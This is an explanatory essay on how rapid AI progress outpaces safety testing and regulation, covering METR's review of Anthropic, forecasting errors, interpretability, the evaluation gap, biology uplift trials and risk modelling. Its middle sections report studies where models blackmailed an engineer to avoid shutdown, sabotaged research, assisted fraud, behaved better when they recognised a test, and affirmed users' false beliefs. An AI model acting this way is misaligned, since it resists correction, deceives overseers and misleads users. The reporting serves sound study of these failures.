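Public models show only part of the pace of progress, since companies have better unreleased ones. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, Anthropic let METR examine internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and interview about 15 staff. In its report of 5 November, METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, the speed-up was 1.9-fold, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

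METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its research, though with much uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Anthropic staff who used the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence because staff gave them little thought and because an individual's productivity gain is not the same as the company's. METR also warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow.

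Outsiders cannot check most of this. According to long extracts in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The cuts include a detailed description of the data and the analysis of what might slow progress down. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That reason is plausible, but the cuts leave the public relying on METR's judgement for a number that governments may want to act on.

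### How far the forecasters missed

Fast progress would be easier to manage if people could see it coming. In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compared forecasts with what had happened over the previous 18 months. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, included some of his own:

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
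|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
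| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Median AI researcher in a 2024 survey: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's two benchmark forecasts were bolder than most people's. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, were among the least accurate, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated the pace of progress. The heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it, and what they promised within six months typically took six to 18 months.

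Todd chose which forecasts to score and had already argued for fast progress, so the sample is not neutral. But others also underestimated progress. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, and Cotra thought the guess was much too conservative (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Assessors who plan their tests around what experts expect next year are likely to prepare for models that are too weak.

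### The assessed model is soon out of date

The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 was partly out of date when it was published. Its writers had finished in early December 2024, less than two months before. Later that December, OpenAI announced results for o3, a new model that did far better than any earlier model on some of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and science. Bengio, as chair, added a note on o3 at the front, warning readers that AI had gained abilities since the experts wrote their risk assessments. By October 2025, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl had concluded in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that one report a year was not enough.

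Tests of single models have the same problem on a shorter timescale. METR needs at least one or two weeks to measure a model's time horizon, and when it added Mythos Preview in May 2026, it had no figures for three other recent models, including GPT-5.5. The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that Anthropic finished training two more internal models between August and October, roughly the months METR spent at the company. Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that if each model helps to build the next one sooner, assessors also have less time to check each model before it is used to build the next.

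Reassuring results go out of date faster than alarming ones. If testers show that a model can help someone build a weapon, they can expect its successors to have the same ability unless the developer acts to prevent it. If they show that no current model can do so, that may stop being true within months. An old assessment still applies to the many products that run on the old model, but it is of little use for judging the models that worry people most.

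A safety assessment can mislead for reasons other than rapid progress. Anthropic published a risk report in August 2026, and METR, which also reviewed a private version, concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR was criticizing how the report described what was already happening in August, so more frequent testing would not have fixed the problem.

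### Gains after release

A model can also become more capable after its assessment without further training. Users can give it tools, write better instructions, or let it compute for longer on each problem.

The effect of extra computing is easy to work out in a simple case. Suppose a model finds a working exploit in 20% of attempts, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is

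1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

A tester who allowed one attempt would report a 20% success rate, but an attacker who made ten would have an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. Repeated attempts help only if the attacker can tell which one succeeded, which is easy with an exploit and hard with, say, a research plan. They also don't help on problems that the model never solves. METR found that, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third, so repeated attempts would help only with the rest.

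The software around a model also affects its test results. When METR moved its tests to a different set-up, the estimated time horizon of GPT-4o on the same tasks fell from about nine minutes to six. METR took this as evidence that the model was somewhat sensitive to the surrounding software and the wording of instructions. Other models changed less. Differences of this size are small compared with a trend of repeated doublings, but they are large enough to matter when a developer has to decide whether a model falls just below a danger threshold.

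The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, suspects that much of the recent progress comes from code interpreters, automatic checking and other tools more than from larger models, and he offers this as a reason for calm. For assessors it is closer to a reason for concern, because customers can add many of the same tools to a model after it has passed its tests. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl likewise found that the gains of 2025 came largely without larger training runs. Assessors can test with the best tools they have and leave a safety margin for better ones, but they can only guess how large it should be.

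### When models outgrow the tests

The best score on FrontierMath rose from about 10% at the start of 2025 to 40% at the end of that year and 94% by September 2026. The benchmark is now close to saturated, so a model slightly better than the leader would score about the same as one that is vastly better.

METR's time horizons reached the same limit. By early 2026 the best models could do all but a few of its tasks, and the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 hours to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, suggested in April that METR's chart might soon be obsolete. In May METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Marcus replies that there is still plenty of room to measure progress if models are required to succeed 80% or 95% of the time. That is true, and these higher success rates are more useful to a company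 that wants dependable software. They are less reassuring about misuse, because an attacker may need to succeed only once.

Saturation is a particular problem for safety tests. A developer can argue that a model is safe because it fails an easy version of a dangerous task. Once models pass the easy version, the developer can no longer make that argument, even if the models still can't do the dangerous task itself. The developer then needs a harder test, which takes longer to build, and rapid progress leaves less time to build it. Someone has to spend days on each long task to find out how long it takes, and people have to judge the answers to open-ended tasks.

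### Two years of delay

A quantity that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(T/d) over a delay of T months. If a law takes two years to pass, the quantity doubles about 3.4 times in that period at METR's original rate of once every seven months, and six times at the faster rate of once every four months.

| Delay | Growth if it doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 4 months |
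|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.8-fold | 2.8-fold |
| 1 year | 3.3-fold | 8-fold |
| 2 years | 11-fold | 64-fold |

Starting from a horizon of 16 hours, 11-fold growth would lead to tasks that take a person about a month of full-time work, and 64-fold growth to tasks of about six months. Lawmakers would have to write rules for one outcome without knowing whether the other would occur. The uncertainty is wider still with METR's later estimate of the faster rate, a doubling every 129 days with a 95% interval of 104 to 158 days. Over two years, the ends of that interval give 130-fold and 25-fold growth.

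The arithmetic shows that a law's fixed description of what models can do is likely to be wrong by the time the law passes. It doesn't settle whether lawmakers should act early or wait, and it doesn't show that danger grows 64-fold. Fithian's result shows that equal multiples of the horizon are not equal steps in difficulty, and Lewis (2026) argues more broadly in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has units of constant size.

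### Reasons to worry less

Benchmarks exaggerate how much changes in practice. Naam compared METR-style projections with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the models completed real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI (after an adjustment in the models' favour) and about nine minutes at Google. The projected task lengths were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam also found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the projections implied.

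OpenAI's own account supports the point about level more than the point about pace. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that the success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. The October models did better on the longer tasks than the March models did on tasks half as long, which suggests that the length of task the models could manage at least doubled in seven months. Success also varied widely by type of task. It was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

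People can also misjudge how useful AI is. In a randomised trial by METR in early 2025, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI, yet believed it had reduced their time by 20%, according to the abstract in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. The tools in that trial are now far behind current ones. METR (2026) reported in February that the results of its attempt to repeat the trial were hard to interpret, because some developers were less likely to finish the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them.

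Adoption is slower than invention. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, from Faster, Please!, describes how companies hesitate to hand work over to AI even after record test results. Todd notes that most forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. Slow adoption gives governments time to deal with harms that depend on widespread use, such as lost jobs, but much less time to deal with cyberattacks or weapons, where a few early users can do the harm, or with the use of models inside the companies that build them.

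Governments have regulated fast-moving technologies before. In 1926, when aircraft designs were changing quickly, the United States passed a law to license pilots and certify aircraft. Its National Institutes of Health issued safety guidelines for genetic engineering in 1976, a few years after the first experiments, and relaxed them as evidence came in. A fixed limit worked less well in the 1990s, when the US government restricted exports of computers above a set speed and had to raise the limit repeatedly as ordinary machines caught up. These cases suggest that a law can keep up with rapid progress if it sets lasting duties, such as a duty to test, and lets an agency revise the tests and thresholds.

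## What do researchers not yet understand about these models, and how far can testing make up for it?

The value of a legal duty to test depends on how good the tests are. Doctors could trust aspirin without a theory of how it worked because they had seen its effects in similar patients. Tests can replace understanding in this way as long as new cases resemble the tested ones. Otherwise, a theory is needed to predict which results will carry over, and no good one exists for general-purpose AI. Developers extrapolate from small models to larger ones and from test questions to real requests, and they are often wrong.

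### Predicting abilities before training

A new model's loss, roughly its average error in predicting the next piece of text, is easy to predict because it falls smoothly as training compute grows. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company predicted GPT-4's final loss from models that used at most one ten-thousandth of the compute. But a regulator who wants to know whether a model will be able to write an exploit can't tell from its loss.

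*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it could not have been predicted by extending the trend from the smaller models. One of its examples is simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers. Versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, and then the score rose sharply. If dangerous abilities emerge in this way, tests of one model may not help predict whether the next will have them.

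Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the suddenness came largely from the scoring. Suppose an answer consists of ten symbols, the model gets each one right with probability p, and the examiner gives credit only if all ten are right. The score is then

p¹⁰

If p rises from 50% to 70%, the score rises only from 0.1% to about 3%. If p rises by the same amount again, to 90%, the score jumps to 35%. The model has improved steadily, but the graph shows a sudden leap. Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the supposedly emergent abilities in a large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules, one of which was this all-or-nothing kind.

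Later studies found evidence for both sides. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found that performance on some tasks stays at the level of guessing until the loss falls below a threshold, even with smooth scoring. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) compared about 100 public models and found that several of the disputed abilities follow a smooth S-shaped curve, which researchers can predict from smaller models.

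So the jumps are less mysterious than they seemed in 2022, but forecasters still have to know which task to measure and how to score it, and they can't do that for an ability they haven't thought of. Smooth scores are also of limited comfort, because harm often depends on complete success. An exploit with nine correct steps out of ten doesn't work. An assessor who counts only working exploits may therefore see nothing until the model is close to succeeding, but tracking the individual steps may give an earlier warning. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues still wrote that developers cannot always predict what behaviours will emerge when they train a new model.

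### What interpretability can show

A developer can read every number inside a model, but it is much harder to work out what the numbers do. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to trace a model's output back to the steps that produced it. *The Beauty of Something Grown* describes what they could do if they succeeded. They could see why a model behaved strangely, turn down a tendency to deceive, and scan a model for deception while it worked. The essay compares today's models with early steam engines, which people used long before thermodynamics explained them. (Their boilers also exploded fairly often.)

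Researchers first hoped to find one neuron for each concept, such as a neuron that responds only to cats, but many neurons responded to several unrelated things. In 2023 they had more success studying combinations of neurons with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that describes a model's activity as a small number of "features" from a very long list. In small models, many of these features seemed to match recognisable concepts.

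*God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts how this hope faded in 2024 and 2025. Different teams produced different lists of features for the same model. A feature labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious text, or to text with no logical connection to religion. Lie detectors built from the features generally did no better than those built with simpler methods. The simplest method is the linear probe. For example, a researcher averages a model's activity over many texts about cats, then checks how closely new activity resembles that average. A probe can show that the model's activity contains information about cats, but not that the model uses this information in its answer.

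Some researchers have since returned to single neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that single neurons give as compact a description of a model's computation as sparse autoencoders do. Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire argues that researchers misread the early evidence and that most neurons in large language models have one central concept. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, Goodfire estimated that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, according to the extracts in thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*. (A neuron's activity can be positive or negative, and each direction is a pole.)

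Some staff at OpenAI saw this as a historic moment, while several interpretability researchers were much calmer. thezvi calls it an important result but says it doesn't mean interpretability will soon be solved. That seems right even if the 90% figure holds up, because a safety assessor needs to know what the neurons will do together on untested inputs, and a list of what each one responds to doesn't provide that.

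Interpretability researchers are open about the gaps in their field. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, January 2025) brought together people from more than a dozen organisations to set out what remained unsolved. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, explains in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* why the team has moved to practical safety problems where it can test its methods on today's models. Bengio and colleagues warn that interpretability methods depend on major simplifying assumptions and can mislead people who use them incorrectly. For now, investigators can use these methods to help work out why a model did something odd, but not to certify that a model will never do something dangerous.

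### Training that carries over unevenly

Developers train models to be honest and to refuse harmful requests, but this training can cover only some of the situations in which a model will be used. Bengio and colleagues note that safeguards may fail when a user writes in a language that is uncommon in the training data or puts a harmful request in the past tense.

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in Anthropic's own models. They concluded that Claude 4's safety training had a gap because almost all of it consisted of conversations, whereas the dilemmas gave the model tools and left it to act.

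Researchers suspect that a model in an unfamiliar situation falls back on what it learned in pre-training, which includes a great deal of science fiction about dangerous AI. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Fiction could also help. In one experiment, further training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and stories about AIs that behave well cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

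The team then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several other sets of examples and measured how often, on average, it misbehaved across three kinds of dilemma: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. The amounts of text are in tokens, the words and parts of words that a model processes.

| Added training examples | Amount of text | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
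| An AI in a similar dilemma behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, but the AI also explains its values | About 29 million tokens | About 3% |
| More examples of the AI explaining its values | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| An AI advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The advice worked as well as a set of examples 28 times larger that looked much more like the test. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each one to fit the company's principles, and without that step the rate was 19%.

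A low rate on this test could still be misleading. Training on dilemmas similar to the test lowered the rate but did not improve the model's results on separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such dilemmas, had a blackmail rate close to zero but misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training. The training had removed a symptom that could have alerted testers to the wider problem.

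Kutasov and colleagues show that some safety training carries over to new situations. They found out which kind by trying many variants, and several of the results surprised them. Developers can sometimes find training that carries over, but they have no theory for predicting how far it will.

Researchers keep finding new failures when they test models in new scenarios. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models that sabotaged code or assisted fraud while acting as agents. Anthropic cautions that its automated audits are only proxies for real-world misbehaviour.

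### Two studies of the evaluation gap

Tests before release often fail to predict how a model behaves in use. Bengio and colleagues call this the evaluation gap and illustrate it with two studies, but those studies support narrower conclusions than Bengio and colleagues draw.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, collected 1,617 real conversations between people and chatbots. They had the replies rewritten in a warmer tone with the same content, and fine-tuned five models on them, including GPT-4o and two versions of Llama. They then asked the original and the warm models factual and medical questions, and questions that tested whether the models would promote falsehoods and conspiracy theories.

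The warm models made more errors than the originals. The study's abstract gives an increase of 10 to 30 percentage points, and Bengio and colleagues repeat that figure, but most of the averages in the results are lower. On plain questions the increase was 7.4 points. It was 8.6 points on medical questions and 4.9 on trivia. The increase was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France, and about 12 points when the user expressed sadness.

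The change mostly did not show up on general benchmarks. The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on one test. They also refused harmful requests at similar rates. To check whether any fine-tuning would have caused the errors, the researchers trained two models to be cold instead. These did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates from 3 points higher to 13 points lower, so warmth seems to be the cause.

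Ibrahim and colleagues found these errors in a laboratory, using existing question sets with a sentence or two added, although Bengio and colleagues infer that some harms surface only during deployment. A developer who thought to test for these errors could have found them before release. The study shows that a good score on a general benchmark is weak evidence that a model will correct an unhappy user who is wrong. It also shows how much a customer's choice of tone can change a model that has already passed its tests.

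Bengio and colleagues say that the medical study, *Real-World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)*, found unsafe or ambiguous answers from models with strong benchmark scores, across more than 300,000 real interactions. The interactions were test calls to a single company's product, a voice agent that handled patient education, follow-up calls and administration but did not diagnose. Munjal Shah, the chief executive of the company, Hippocratic AI, said that it had hired 6,234 licensed US clinicians, who tested the product in 307,038 calls. The clinicians flagged anything that worried them, the company's nurses reviewed the flags, and doctors decided the difficult cases.

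Over four versions of the agent, the share of calls with correct medical advice rose from about 80% to 99.38%. Advice that risked minor harm fell from 1.32% in the second version to 0.07% in the fourth. Advice that risked severe harm rose from 0.06% in the second version to 0.10% in the third, and the testers found none in the fourth. The company's later paper, *Perfecting Human–AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026), confirms that this testing happened before deployment. The study is therefore mainly evidence that a very large test can find faults in a product with a declared purpose, and that its maker can then fix many of them.

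These results call for some caution because the company was assessing its own product and its two accounts don't fully agree. For instance, the later paper reports 99.58% for the final version. It also says that the risk of severe harm was completely eliminated, but finding no severe errors in a test can't show that. Not all of the 307,000 calls tested the final version. Even if they had, the rule of three would allow up to about one severe error in 100,000 calls. At that rate, there could be about 18 severe errors in 1.85 million calls, the number the company had already made to patients with earlier versions.

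A test can also mislead if the model recognises it as a test. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, and a model that does so may behave better in the test. This can make a pass much weaker evidence of good behaviour. Suppose a well-behaved model always passes a certain test, while a badly behaved one passes 20% of the time if it takes the test for real use. A pass then multiplies the odds that the model is well behaved by 1/0.2, or 5. If the badly behaved model recognises the test half the time and always passes when it does, it passes 60% of the time overall, and a pass multiplies the odds by only about 1.7.

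When a model can recognize that it is being tested, this mainly makes passed tests less reliable, since a failed test is still informative. More realistic tests help, and interpretability may too. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* includes Anthropic's research into test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the examples that influenced Nanda.

### Can a model help a novice make a biological weapon?

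Benchmarks usually leave out the person using the model. A model may identify an illness correctly from a written description and still be little help to a patient who forgets to mention the main symptom. This gap also limits tests for misuse. To find out whether a model would help a novice make a biological weapon, testers need to know what novices can do with it, but they cannot let novices try to make one.

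They use substitutes instead. In a trial that Anthropic described when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, small groups of participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who also had Claude Opus 4, without its usual safeguards, scored 63%. Anthropic couldn't rule out that the model had crossed the company's danger threshold, so it released the model with stricter protections. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT Agent that July.

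*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a trial in which novices had up to 13 hours for the longest of a set of computer-based biology tasks. Novices with access to language models were about 4.2 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). The novices with language models also did better than experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

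Laboratory work gave a different result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 in which 153 novices attempted harmless laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet.

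The trial cannot rule out that AI gave real help in the laboratory, because so few people finished that even a large effect could have gone unnoticed. If AI had doubled the success rate, from 6.6% to about 13%, a trial of this size would have found a statistically significant difference only about a quarter of the time. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 69% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the other group. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have hindered people slightly or helped them substantially.

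Together, the trials suggest that mid-2025 models helped novices much more with written and computer-based work than with laboratory work. This is modestly reassuring, because practical skill is one of the main obstacles to making a weapon. But the models in the laboratory trial were out of date when the results appeared in February 2026, and they are far behind current ones. The trials also tested novices, and someone with laboratory training might gain more from the same advice or might need it less.

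The safeguards of 2025 were therefore a response to uncertainty. The developers could no longer rule out that their models could take a novice all the way to a weapon, because the models did too well on the easier tests that earlier models had failed. The developers had not shown that the models could actually do this.

### Putting a number on the risk

In probabilistic risk assessment, engineers in the nuclear industry break a possible accident into a chain of events, estimate the probability of each event, multiply the probabilities, and add up the results for all the chains they can think of. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) starts from a model's capabilities and knowledge and traces the paths by which these could lead to harm in society.

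Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, begin with the risk as it would be without AI. They describe a scenario, split it into quantities that someone can estimate, and then use benchmark scores to judge how much a model would change each quantity. In simplified form, for a type of cyberattack:

expected yearly harm = attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × damage per successful attack

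In a companion report, the same group applied the method to nine types of cyberattack. Experts estimated what each quantity would be for a given benchmark score, and a computer combined the estimates by sampling at random from the experts' ranges. Language models playing the role of experts provided additional estimates.

The answers come with wide error bars, and a little arithmetic shows why. Suppose each of the four quantities in the formula could be three times too high or three times too low. If the errors are independent, some of them cancel, and the uncertainty in the product of n such quantities is a factor of

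3^√n

With four quantities, the combined error is a factor of 3², or 9, in either direction, so the top of the range is 81 times the bottom. Errors with a common cause don't cancel. If the same experts underestimate AI in all four estimates, as most forecasters have done lately, the result could be too low by a factor of 3⁴, or 81.

A threefold error may be an underestimate. Nuclear engineers have records of how often valves and pumps fail, but nobody has comparable records of AI-assisted biological attacks, and there may never be enough attacks to produce them. Estimating real success rates from benchmark scores also adds error from the evaluation gap. And the error bars cover only the scenarios in the model, so a way of causing harm that nobody has thought of adds nothing to the estimated total, however likely it is.

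Such estimates are more useful for comparisons. When a developer estimates how much a safeguard reduces the risk, the number of attackers appears in both the before and after figures, so it largely cancels out, provided the safeguard doesn't change how many people try. The calculation also shows which quantity contributes most to the uncertainty, and so which trial would be worth running next.

Absolute limits are harder to use. According to Bengio and colleagues, AI companies' safety frameworks typically have no explicit numerical limits on risk, unlike safety frameworks in aviation and nuclear power. Suppose a regulator set a limit of one catastrophe in 10,000 years, and a developer's best estimate equaled that limit. If the estimate could be off by a factor of nine in either direction, the true rate could be anywhere from one in 90,000 years to one in about 1,100 years, and the regulator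 could not tell from the calculation whether the model was within the limit.

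## Should governments act before the evidence is in?

A regulator who cannot tell whether a model's risk is acceptable still has to decide whether to restrict the model. Bengio called this the "evidence dilemma" in the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*. AI sometimes advances quickly and unexpectedly, so governments often have to weigh its risks before much scientific evidence exists. Early measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but governments that wait for stronger evidence may be unprepared or too late to reduce the risk at all.

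In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues instead warn that acting early can entrench ineffective measures. This is worse than wasted effort, because an ineffective rule that stays in force can keep out a better one. Neither edition recommends a policy.

There is already clear evidence of harm from AI-enabled scams, non-consensual intimate imagery, bias and privacy violations. The dilemma of whether to act early applies to AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks, large job losses and loss of control, for which the evidence is partial. In 2025, experts disagreed about whether the danger from these was a few years or several decades away.

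### A high bar of proof

In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of frontier models, and said that policy must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had written to Newsom that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. That December, Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that governments should keep to existing regulation until they understand AI's marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond that of existing computer systems.

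It is sensible to ask about marginal risk, because restricting a chatbot achieves little if a search engine gives a criminal the same help. But marginal risk takes a long time to measure. The 2025 laboratory trial with novices was one attempt, and the models it tested were out of date by the time the results appeared.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, quote these statements and reply that a high bar of proof favours inaction. They object to treating the existing evidence as a fair sample of the risks, not to evidence itself. Companies hold much of that evidence and choose what to publish. In February 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause.

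Some harms are also harder to measure than others. Researchers can easily count a model's openly prejudiced statements, but subtler bias in how it describes people is harder to detect. A good record can also precede a disaster, as when the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 after nine successful flights. Nine successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28%, by the same formula that applies when a model passes every test.

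Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries' campaigns to delay regulation. That comparison is a reason to check who is asking for delay, but a company that would benefit from delay may still be right that a particular rule would do no good.

### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which limit how they do it, for example by making them keep records. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. The researchers accept that poor understanding can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to introduce process rules sooner, because these rules produce the missing information.

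They list 15 goals for such rules, including a register of frontier models, risk assessments by outsiders, reports of serious incidents and protection for whistleblowers. In February 2025 they judged that the EU had fully adopted nine of the 15, while the UK and the US had each fully adopted only one, a government institute that studies AI risks.

A duty to keep records matters because companies otherwise have a reason to avoid keeping them. An engineer's email about a design fault may later help someone sue, so lawyers commonly advise companies to be careful about putting hazards in writing. If every developer has to document its risks, and courts can compare developers' records, the careful developer gains an advantage.

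The obvious objection to reporting requirements is that they will grow and eventually lead to restrictions. Casper and colleagues reply that process rules are usually much less burdensome than restrictions, and that large developers have already promised to do much of what these rules would require. They add that if the information later persuades lawmakers to go further, evidence-based policy is working as it should. This reply answers the worry about restrictions well, but it underrates the burden of collecting information that nobody has the staff to read.

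After the veto, Newsom commissioned a report on how California should govern AI. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) neither support nor oppose any particular bill. They count historical comparisons, simulations and adversarial tests as evidence, as well as observed harm. They note that people could predict a nuclear weapon would cause extensive harm without seeing one explode. They also recommend more disclosure, outside evaluation, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting harm after release. Casper and colleagues list many of the same measures, although they had criticised an earlier article by Bommasani and others for asking for strong evidence before "highly committal" policy.

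### What the historical cases show

Bommasani and colleagues draw on three histories, including those of tobacco and oil. Strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer appeared in the 1950s, but the first US rule, in 1966, required only a mild warning on the packet. Tobacco companies had confirmed the danger in their own research while publicly casting doubt on it. In 1968 a study for the American Petroleum Institute linked carbon dioxide to rising temperatures and melting ice caps, and oil companies later played down such findings. Because companies in both cases concealed or disputed evidence that already existed, these two histories support disclosure and independent checks more than they support restrictions on risks that nobody has yet demonstrated.

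The third history, that of the internet, fits the dilemma better. Experts were warning about weak computer security by 1976. In 1988 the Morris worm, a program written by a student, spread to between 5% and 10% of all machines on the internet within a day. The authorities prosecuted the student, but the insecure design stayed and became much harder to change as more people depended on it.

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, draw the opposite lesson from the early internet. They think the US government's hands-off approach to it has held up well, and contrast it with the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, an attempt to regulate home taping in advance that personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. The two readings are compatible, since a light touch may have both helped the internet grow and left it insecure. Neither set of cases is a random sample. The early warnings about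 tobacco and oil were right, but anyone arguing for waiting can choose cases in which early warnings were wrong.

### Resilience instead of restriction

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out a different approach in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They expect AI to change society profoundly, as electricity did, but gradually, because people and organisations take time to adopt it. They think most of its benefits and harms arise when people deploy it, which leaves many chances to intervene after a model is built.

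Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if nobody knows whether it is zero and further research could settle the question. Early in 2025, for instance, astronomers gave an asteroid a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and more measurements then resolved the doubt. Narayanan and Kapoor put catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI pursues goals that conflict with human survival, in this category. They argue that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

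Narayanan and Kapoor instead favor resilience, the capacity of a society to withstand harm and recover from it. Governments would act early, but mostly by protecting the targets of an attack and making the steps an attacker needs harder to carry out. They could screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials to guard against biological weapons. They could also help hospitals, schools and power companies find and fix their own security flaws to guard against hacking. Such measures would help whether or not the attacker used AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also support disclosure requirements, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers.

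They admit that one part of their programme could backfire. Making powerful models widely available, including by releasing their weights, would help defenders and encourage competition if AI develops as they expect. But if someone built a superintelligence, wide availability could make that system harder to control.

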